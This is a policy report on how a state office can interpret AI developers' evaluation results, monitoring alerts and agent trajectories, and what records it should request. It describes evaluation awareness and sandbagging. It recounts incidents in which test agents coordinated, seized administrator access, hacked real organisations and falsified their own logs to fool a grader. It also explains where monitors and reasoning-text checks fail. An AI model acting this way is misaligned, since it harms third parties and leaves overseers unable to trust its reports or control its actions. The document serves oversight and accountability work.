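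The office also needs the developer's definition of cheating. AISI defines it as any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that, by this definition, every model AISI tested on cybersecurity cheated at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests. METR's definition also covers exploiting bugs in the test environment, so its rates are not comparable with AISI's.

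### Abandoned and unreported tests

A developer can mislead an office with accurate results by choosing which ones to send. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10 percent of the time, and the developer treats ten straight failures as a pass. A set of ten attempts has about a 35 percent chance of passing. If the developer runs five sets and reports only the most reassuring one, the chance that it can report a pass is 1 − (1 − 0.35)^5, or about 88 percent.

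Even an honest team will naturally look for mistakes in a test that gives an alarming result, fix what it finds and try again, but it has less reason to check a test that gives a reassuring result.

Evaluators are right to drop some runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the simulation in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, because an unrelated infrastructure problem cut one short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's result to 11 of 12, which hardly changes the conclusion. Readers can work this out because AISI disclosed the dropped run.

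AISI also disclosed a more serious fault, a misconfiguration that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The result therefore can't show that the models could have got in from outside. Mistakes like this sometimes surface only after publication. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after releasing the model because it had misconfigured the test. A developer that finds such an error in a result it has sent to the office should have to send a correction.

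The best protection against selective reporting is a register of tests. Before each test begins, the developer writes one line giving the test's name, the date, the model version and the planned number of attempts. Afterwards, the developer adds whether the test finished and, if not, why. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason.

Developers will rightly object that registering every test would be absurd, because their researchers try out hundreds of quick experiments. A register could be limited to the tests a developer uses to judge catastrophic risk and any others whose results someone reported to the people making that judgment. A developer could still call an awkward test "exploratory", but it would have to do so before seeing the result.

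### From a score to a conclusion about risk

Companies often define their thresholds in words instead of numbers. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, involves finding unknown flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level after an investigation in which the model, among other things, built a complete attack that escaped a browser's protections. An official can't check a judgment like this by comparing two numbers, but can ask what result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion and when the company wrote that down.

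Two reasonable tests of the same danger can also give conflicting results. OpenAI and AISI both tested whether a model would attack something outside its assignment, and both tests ran without the cyber safeguards. OpenAI gave its models nearly impossible hacking problems and placed an easier but forbidden target nearby. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4 percent of the time, and Astra never did. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra did much worse than Sol.

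OpenAI warned in the system card that the result of zero on this test did not show Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A summary that cited only this test would be accurate but would still mislead an official, so it's worth asking whether anyone has tested the same risk in another way.

Test environments can be less or more secure than real networks. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. "Zero Energy" had stronger security, but a British cybersecurity official, Peter Haigh, said its results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

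The gap between test results and real-world performance is widest in biology, because a model can answer questions about a laboratory procedure much better than a beginner can carry it out. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that directly measured how well beginners do laboratory work. They assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet while attempting a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material.

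In the AI group, 5.2 percent of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. Only four or five people in each group succeeded, far too few to detect a moderate effect. The researchers then pooled the data from individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A developer could accurately report that this trial found "no significant difference", but the interval ranges from AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed to making them more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show that those models were no help, and it is weak evidence about the models that staff use now.

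### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It most obviously affects tests of behaviour, but it can also lead a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in tests of ability.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an early measurement of how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Covert actions by o3 fell from 13 percent of test runs to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they were aware of the test and more if they were unaware of it. Some of the improvement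 might therefore disappear outside the test.

Evaluation awareness has increased since then. OpenAI's Astra system card describes using the new model to replay 54,218 tasks from employees' earlier coding work. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original work. In Apollo's tests, which were less like ordinary work, Astra's rate was 41.1 percent at high effort and 50.6 percent at maximum effort.

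Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often showed signs of test awareness and Apollo had only three days for testing. In one test, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

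These figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning. The true rates are probably higher, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could and has more control over what it writes.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had recognized the simulation, the test would overstate the danger. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behavior. But it noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation and then exceeded their permitted limits.

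A developer can help an office interpret its test results by also reporting them without the runs in which the model mentioned a test, which takes fairly little work. When OpenAI did this for the replayed coding tasks, Astra had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53 percent for all tasks. That is mildly reassuring, though it can't rule out that the model recognized tests without saying so.

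A developer can also measure how realistic a test looks. OpenAI showed a model pairs of records, one from real work and one from a replay, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the Astra replay 42.6 percent of the time, whereas it would pick a perfect imitation about 50 percent of the time. Developers could run the same check on their other tests, which are probably less realistic.

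### Keeping test items secret

Test questions become much less useful once they are public. Companies train their models on large amounts of internet text, so a published question may end up in the training data with its answer, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A developer might also train on similar tasks without copying any of them, which raises the score without necessarily making the model safer elsewhere. Some biological and hacking tasks would also be dangerous to publish because people could misuse them.

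OpenAI's system card describes ways to address the first two problems. The company built several of its behaviour tests only after it had finished training Astra. In its tests of resistance to manipulative prompts, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that it had never used to generate training data. An office can ask a developer which tests it kept separate from training in these ways, without seeing the test questions.

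A developer could also send:

- a short description of each group of tasks, with the time a human expert needs;
- results for each task under a code number, so that officials can see whether a few easy ones account for most of the successes;
- two or three retired tasks with their grading rules;
- the results of a search for the test questions in the training data.

Descriptions of a benchmark would be enough for most purposes, but they can miss flaws in individual problems. OpenAI discovered the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified by examining the problems themselves, and a description would not have revealed them. Someone outside the company should therefore read a sample of the tasks, in a secure room if they are hazardous.

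Tests written by outsiders must also be kept from the developer. If AISI or METR shares its tasks with a state office, the office must not pass them on to the company whose model they test. Even asking the company a detailed question about a wrong answer could reveal a task.

### A minimum list

An office that can't ask for everything should start with records that are cheap to provide and could undermine a conclusion by themselves. In order of priority, it should request:

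1. The model versions and safeguards in each test, beside those that staff actually use. An official needs no technical training to spot a mismatch, and a serious one can make the rest of the evidence irrelevant.
2. The number of tasks and attempts, with separate counts of successes, failures, refusals, cheating and dropped runs. These are enough to calculate a confidence interval and see how much depends on the developer's counting rules.
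3. The instructions, tools, and time and token limits, with scores at two or more limits. If the score was still rising, the developer has only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.
4. The register of tests for the same risk, including abandoned ones and those that gave a different answer.
5. The threshold, the date the developer set it, and the result that would have changed its conclusion.
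6. The grading rules and the number of errors that people found when they checked a sample, especially among the failures.
7. The share of runs in which the model mentioned being in a test, and the result without those runs.
8. Task descriptions and a few example tasks, or access to them in a secure room. These take the most effort to protect and to read, so the office could reserve them for the one or two conclusions it examines closely.

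## What monitoring outputs and model trajectories can show

METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned in March that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. Monitoring outputs and trajectories can also come from real work, where this problem is smaller. But a large developer produces far more of them than anyone can read, so an office has to know which ones to ask for.

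### From activity to response

Monitoring prevents harm only if four steps all work.

| Step | What the office needs to know | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which runs the company monitors, and whether the monitor reads reasoning text and tool calls or only network traffic | Numbers of monitored and unmonitored runs for each kind of work |
| Alert | What triggers an alert | The monitor's rules, and its results on misbehaviour that staff planted |
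| Review | Who looks at the alert, how soon, and with what expertise | Reviewers' notes, with times |
| Response | Who can stop a run, and when they must | Decisions taken, including decisions to let a run continue |

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came after failures at several of these steps. The attackers were agents, meaning models that work on their own with tools, and they were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three alerts:

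- On June 27 a security tool noticed agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On July 5, after heavy use by agents had knocked the store offline, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store with new restrictions and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
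- On July 19 another alert pointed to unusual activity linked to ExploitGym. The next day OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

OpenAI could truthfully have reported that its monitoring raised alerts on June 27 and July 5 and that staff investigated both, without mentioning that nobody stopped the test. The staff who responded in June found the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp its importance. In late May, an internal team had also seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

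OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may well be the company's most useful reform. On June 27, responders traced the alert to real activity by agents, but the test continued. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause the test if they had classed the alert as serious.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after it knew what to look for. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, so an earlier warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

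### Coverage

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored models' reasoning text mainly where staff used the models for coding. It paid less attention to research workloads, which include training and tests, and the attack came from a research workload.

An overall coverage figure can hide a gap like this. If a company monitors 98 percent of its runs and the other 2 percent are hacking tests with the safeguards switched off, much of the danger may lie in that 2 percent. The office should therefore ask for separate figures for coding, research, training and testing. OpenAI later claimed to monitor all "internal deployments" that use tools, but it is unclear whether a test counts as a deployment.

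Developers may also cite evidence from the wrong setting. OpenAI found that giving its models the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have these, so the result provides little evidence about the risk from internal research.

### What a thousand alerts can mean

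Suppose a company's staff start a million runs in a quarter, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 80 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It therefore raises:

- 10 × 0.8 = 8 real alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

Of about 1,008 alerts, only 8 are real, or one in 126. The monitor misses the other two harmful runs completely.

More generally, if *b* is the share of runs that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

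*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When harmful runs are this rare, the number of alerts depends almost entirely on coverage and false alarms. The table changes one assumption at a time. In the coverage row, the harmful runs are spread evenly between monitored and unmonitored work.

| Situation | Alerts | Real alerts | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,008 | 8 | 2 |
| The monitor catches 20% of harmful runs | 1,002 | 2 | 8 |
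| The company monitors only half its runs | 504 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 runs are harmful | 1,080 | 80 | 20 |
| The monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless runs | 108 | 8 | 2 |

When most alerts are false alarms, the total number of alerts is a poor measure of how many runs are harmful or how well a monitor catches them. Suppose a monitor raises about 1,000 alerts, 8 of them for harmful runs. If it caught a quarter as many harmful runs, it would raise six fewer alerts. If the number of harmful runs grew tenfold, alerts would rise by about 7 percent. A company that stopped monitoring half its work could also report that alerts had halved, and the drop could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

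People then have to review the alerts. At 20 minutes each, 1,008 alerts take 336 hours, or about two months for one full-time reviewer. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may dismiss a real one too. Modest gaps at each stage can combine into a large one. If the company monitors 90 percent of runs, the monitor flags 80 percent of the harmful runs among them, and reviewers recognise 75 percent of the real alerts, staff learn of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 54 percent of harmful runs.

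A developer can estimate a monitor's false-alarm rate from the alerts that reviewers dismiss. The detection rate is much harder to measure because nobody knows how many harmful runs the monitor missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs won't help much when harm is so rare. In the original example, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.2 percent chance of including either of the two missed runs.

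Developers can instead plant misbehaviour and count how often the monitor flags it. If it flags 16 of 20 planted cases, the measured rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 56 to 94 percent. The test also covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that staff have thought of. Before May 2026, for example, few would have planted a message board shared by hundreds of agents.

Incidents involving many agents should be easier to detect than isolated ones. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A monitor with only a 1 percent chance of flagging each of them, independently, would have had a 99.9 percent chance of flagging at least one. But similar agents may all escape detection for the same reason, so the real chance could be much lower.

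### What a complete trajectory contains

An alert points to a run, and the trajectory lets someone work out what happened in it. A complete one contains:

- the instructions, including standing instructions and any messages from other agents;
- the model version, the safeguards in place and the limits on time and tokens;
- the reasoning text;
- every tool call, with its time and what the tool returned;
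- any point at which the system reset the run or shortened its history;
- the final answer, the score and the reason the run ended.

Even good records can lack some of this information. The transcripts OpenAI gave to outside investigators included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12.

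ExploitGym shows that a score alone may not reveal whether agents did the tasks. The agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing them. They didn't just submit those answers, because they believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such grader, so submitting the answers could have earned the agents perfect scores for hacking they hadn't done.

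An official who looks only at scores can also misread failures, taking them as evidence of what the models can't do and missing the misbehaviour that accompanied them. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so much of the misbehaviour was associated with tasks the models failed.

### What redaction removes

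METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four levels of sensitivity. Transcripts from public models are at the second level, outputs from unreleased models and any transcript with hidden reasoning text are at the third, and details of training and internal incidents are at the fourth. A state that requests trajectories of an unreleased model is therefore asking for material that even a specialist evaluator guards closely.

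Before sharing a model trajectory outside the company, a developer may remove the reasoning text, the names of internal tools, training details and anything that reveals the developer's computing budget. Removing the reasoning usually harms an outside reader's understanding most. Without it, an official can see that a model broke into a company but not whether the model had recognised that the company was real.

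The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used a reasonable compromise, in which the investigators read unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises and OpenAI then decided what they could publish. Their private report had over 100 verbatim passages of reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top of the public report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A state could ask anyone who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a record for the same statement.

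### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21. According to the early public account, the models were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test.

METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. The three researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they were looking for a way to get the scorer to pass their work anyway.

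OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. The disagreement affects what the company should fix, because keeping answers off the internet would do little to stop agents that are trying to find out how the grading works.

The records also showed that a large group of agents had acted together, not just a few runaway models. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board. They assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, and their reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task.

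At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, with some overlap, from agents that had used the message board. Until then, they had mistaken the name of one of the main coordinating agents for a phase of a project. An office that reads only the runs a developer has flagged could make the same kind of mistake.

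OpenAI also limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. Fortune (2026) drew attention to the narrow dates when the report came out. The inquiry left out three important subjects: the agents' earlier behaviour in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI filled in part of the training history itself by searching the reasoning text of past runs, and found changes that a score for the finished model would not have shown. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the models involved. In one run behind the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour.

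METR has proposed a standard set of questions for such investigations, which an office could adapt. According to The Decoder, METR says investigators should establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether training caused the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. The last three questions were outside the scope that OpenAI agreed to.

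### Anthropic's search of old test runs

Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own on July 23, after reading about OpenAI's. Its monitoring had not alerted it to any. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

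The models had instructions saying that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration, they did have access. The transcripts show how differently three models reacted:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
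- An unreleased research model realised late in its run that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argues that the models that recognised a real target and carried on did so because they assumed it was part of the exercise. But in Anthropic's detailed account, Opus 4.7 reasoned this way in only two of its four runs. An official could ask to see what the model wrote in the other two.

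A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Automated searches can cover far more runs, but they depend on knowing what to search for and where.

Anthropic's first search, in July, missed an incident. In September the company reported on a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. By then it had found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to outside systems in January. The company had either left that run out of the July search or overlooked it.

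California's duty to send summaries took effect on January 1, 2026, but Anthropic didn't know about the four incidents until late July, so any summary it sent before then could not have mentioned them. This is a good reason to ask developers how they search old records, and to require a correction when a search changes an earlier conclusion.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28 and shut down all the test runs within an hour. Some of the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The institute had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test while it ran.

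Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, including an attempt to trick a volunteer open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code. He refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The alert had led staff to one of the 10 runs, and they found the other nine only by reviewing the rest.

AISI says that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, which is true across all seven models, but 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent) included an unsanctioned action. Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so these runs weren't independent, and the 21 percent figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take such actions elsewhere. It is still much more informative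 than the average for all seven models.

The transcripts also showed that a mistake in the instructions didn't explain all of the misbehavior. In some runs, the mistake made the agent think it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

The records didn't establish whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a passage of AISI's technical report that calls this uncertain.

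### How far to trust reasoning text

The reasoning text a model writes while it works may omit or misstate what drives its behaviour. Mythos 5 wrote that it must be in a simulation, citing, among other things, that the computers gave the year as 2026. It may have believed this and acted on it, or it may have been justifying what it was going to do anyway. A reader can't tell which from the text, but the text does show that the model had considered the possibility of real harm and continued.

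An official should treat a model's written plan to deceive someone as strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of suspicious writing as only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face aimed to alter the record of their actions, but the agents showed little sign of trying to hide their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning text. If they are right, reasoning text will stay useful as evidence only while developers keep to that practice.

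Monitoring may be less effective on newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than for earlier models, which means that someone reading the model's reasoning is less likely to detect misbehaviour. A detection rate measured with GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be too high for Astra. Developers should repeat their tests with planted misbehaviour on every new model that staff use.

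### Missing and altered records

The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack covered most of what happened. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that their set of transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. Because system resets had erased parts of many transcripts and other files seemed to end early, they think they saw a little over 90 percent of the activity. Few offices will be able to do this kind of check alone, and proving that logs are complete is even harder.

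Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed some, because successful falsification would be hard to see.

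OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the 96 altered transcripts, though the two statements may refer to different runs or logs. A state office with both reports would have reason to ask about the discrepancy, and a developer that stores an independent record of every tool call could answer fairly easily.

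The transcripts are also hard to check because of their length. Many ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart. Another failed to point out that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive, and a second AI reviewer, asked for its opinion, made excuses for the behaviour.

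An office will need AI tools to search records of this size. Where possible, it should use a model other than the one under investigation. It should test the tools on a few transcripts that staff have already read in full, and have a person read the passages that support any serious finding.

### What to request first

As with evaluation results, cheap records that could overturn a conclusion come first. Full trajectories come last because they are the most expensive to protect and read. The office should request:

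1. A list of every kind of internal work, including tests and training, with the number of runs, the share the company monitors and what the monitor can read.
2. Every serious incident that monitoring missed and someone discovered another way, such as through an outage, an outside complaint or a later search. These give the clearest evidence of where the monitoring fails.
3. The full history of each serious alert: when it came, who reviewed it, what they decided and why. This should include alerts that staff investigated and then allowed to continue.
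4. The detection and false-alarm rates for each model in use, with the number and kinds of planted cases.
5. The number of alerts at each level of severity, how long reviews took and how many alerts nobody reviewed. These figures mean little without the coverage and detection rates.
6. A description of any search of old records, with the period, the number of runs, the search method and the findings.
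7. Known gaps in the logs, and any sign that a model altered them.
8. Complete trajectories of the runs behind any serious incident, plus a few that the office picks at random from dismissed alerts and unflagged runs. Officials should see the reasoning text, in a reading room if necessary, with a note of everything the developer removed.

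## What "reasonably available" should mean

An office could ask for every record on the two lists above and still receive very little. The developer may have deleted some records, left others with contractors and never made the rest. A rule that requires evidence therefore has to specify how hard a developer must look for it and whether the developer must ever create it.

"Reasonably available" is an obvious phrase for that limit, but no binding AI law seems to define it. The summary duties in California, New York and Illinois don't use it, and neither does the summary of Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' advice on implementing SB 53. New York's office can define the phrase but doesn't appear to have proposed a definition. Illinois gives auditors the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, a standard that depends on what the auditor needs rather than what the developer can find.

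The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would partly avoid the question. It would require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organization and give it access to unredacted records "at any time" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). But the verifier still couldn't read logs that the developer had already deleted.

### Four readings

What the developer must send depends on how the office reads "reasonably available". Suppose that, for the hacking test with 3 successes in 50 attempts, the developer has a table of results and 30 of the 50 trajectories, but deleted the other 20 to save space. The security firm that built the test network has its own notes on what the model tried. Nobody has yet run the test with an eight-hour limit.

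| Reading | What counts as available | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Records in the developer's own files | The results table and 30 trajectories |
| Obtainable | Also records the developer can get from contractors and evaluators | The security firm's notes |
| Expected | Also records that a similar, careful developer would have | The 20 deleted trajectories |
| New work | Also what the developer could produce with modest effort | A run with an eight-hour limit |

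Each reading includes everything in the rows above it. The developer can't send the 20 deleted trajectories, so under the "expected" reading it would have to say that they are missing and explain why.

"Modest" should be defined with a figure. A typical run on AISI's hardest simulated attack costs $168, so 50 more attempts would cost $8,400 in computing and take some of an engineer's time. Most people would call that modest for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a new laboratory trial with 153 beginners would not be modest.

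### Similar phrases in the chemical rules

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on industrial chemicals, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines "reasonably available information" as information it "possesses or can reasonably generate, obtain, and synthesize" for a risk evaluation within the legal deadline. The definition appears in *Procedures for Chemical Substance Risk Evaluations*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR).

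A rule for AI developers that copied this wording might require more than its drafters intended, because "generate" could include running new tests. The definition describes what EPA itself must consider, and EPA can legally require companies to develop new information. EPA also has three years to finish an evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, while an AI developer normally sends a summary every three months.

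Under the definition, information can be reasonably available to EPA even if it is confidential business information, and this part would work well for AI. A state could likewise treat a trade secret as available and let the developer's concerns affect only how officials access it.

For companies, EPA asks for information "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them. eCFR's *Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* defines this as everything in a company's possession or control, plus what "a reasonable person similarly situated might be expected to possess, control, or know". Possession or control includes:

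- files that employees keep as part of their jobs;
- commercial databases to which the company has bought access;
- files kept by agents who work on the research, development or marketing of the substance;
- information held by parent companies and subsidiaries that take part in that work.

An AI version would probably cover the notes of a contractor hired to attack a model during its development. It is less clear that it would cover an independent evaluator such as METR, which isn't the developer's agent.

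EPA has also used narrower and wider standards. For one set of reports, companies need only send what the responsible managers and supervisors can readily obtain, and "extensive file searches are not required", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Report of readily obtainable information for subparts B and C*. Another definition in the same group of rules, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, also covers information that a reasonable person "could obtain without unreasonable burden". If a state wrote only "reasonably available", a developer could argue for the narrowest of these meanings and an attorney general for the widest.

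EPA's guidance on PFAS shows how the company standard works in practice. PFAS are a large group of fluorinated chemicals used in products from cookware to electrical cables. EPA told companies that had made or imported them in any year from 2011 to 2022 to report on them. Many had never needed to know which of their products contained PFAS, and they sent in dozens of questions. The answers in EPA (2024) include three that would help a state office:

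- A company that lacks an exact figure may send a reasonable estimate. It should answer "not known or reasonably ascertainable" only when it truly can't get the data, and it must keep documents that support that answer.
- A company does not have to test its packaging for PFAS.
- A supplier that won't tell its customer a secret formula can send it directly to EPA.

Under the first of these answers, a developer that told the office "we no longer have the trajectories" would have to keep proof, such as the deletion schedule and the deletion date. The packaging answer suggests that EPA's standard does not require companies to run new experiments, though EPA expects them to search their records and consider asking their suppliers.

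### How courts limit searches of electronic records

Parties to a federal lawsuit have to exchange relevant evidence, and the cost of searching old computer files can exceed the value of the case. Rule 26(b)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this cost. As Hirt (2007), in *The Two-Tier Discovery Provision of Rule 26(b)(2)(B)*, explains, it creates two tiers of electronic records. A party hands over the accessible ones but can hold back those from sources it identifies as "not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost". If the other side objects, the dispute proceeds as follows:

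1. The other side asks the court to order the party to produce the records.
2. The party holding them must prove the burden or cost, according to Case IQ's *Dealing with Inaccessible Electronically Stored Information*.
3. The court can still order production if the side that wants the records shows good cause that outweighs the burden, according to Quimbee's *Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(2)(B)*.
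4. The court may also make that side pay some of the cost, as the legal software company Zapproved notes.

A state could borrow most of this. The duty to identify unsearched sources would probably help an office most. If a developer wrote "we did not search the backup copies of the May test logs", the office would at least learn that the copies exist. It also makes sense for the developer to prove the burden of searching, since nobody else knows how its files are organised.

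The office should ask for a breakdown of any cost the developer claims. In a 2011 case in Arkansas, a defendant said that restoring and reviewing its backup tapes could cost almost $85 million, a figure the court called "absurdly high". The court still thought the plaintiff would have trouble showing good cause. If the office wanted an expensive record, it would need to explain which conclusion the record bears on and why a cheaper one wouldn't do.

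A court can also set a deadline and punish a party that misses it. Without a deadline, a developer could agree that a record is available and take a year to find it. The states' fines apply per violation, so a 100-day delay need not cost more than a one-day delay. EPA's chemical reporting rules allow civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its reporting duties.

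### The reward for keeping less

If "reasonably available" covers only existing records, developers benefit from keeping fewer of them. Suppose two companies run the same hacking test and both get 3 successes in 50 attempts. The first keeps every trajectory, and an official who reads them finds that the time limit cut off 20 working attacks. The second deletes its trajectories after calculating the score, so the official can't check for the same problem, and the first company looks worse because it kept its records.

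This can happen without bad faith. A lawyer might recommend deleting logs after 30 days to limit the damage from a leak, and the office would lose the same evidence.

Anthropic's search of old transcripts, which began in late July 2026, eventually turned up an incident from January. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, that record would have been gone by the start of May. The company would then have had one fewer incident to disclose, and an official comparing developers might have thought it safer than a developer that kept its transcripts.

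The same incentive affects what people write down. A safety researcher who expects the state to read her notes may raise her doubts by phone instead. A retention rule can't do much about this, which is one reason for an office to talk to staff as well as read their files.

A company asked EPA whether it could say that records from 2011 were not reasonably ascertainable because its retention policy would have eliminated them. EPA did not give a plain yes, but repeated that the standard includes what a reasonable company in the same position would have, and that the company must document any claim not to know. A deletion policy may therefore be a poor excuse if similar companies would have kept the records.

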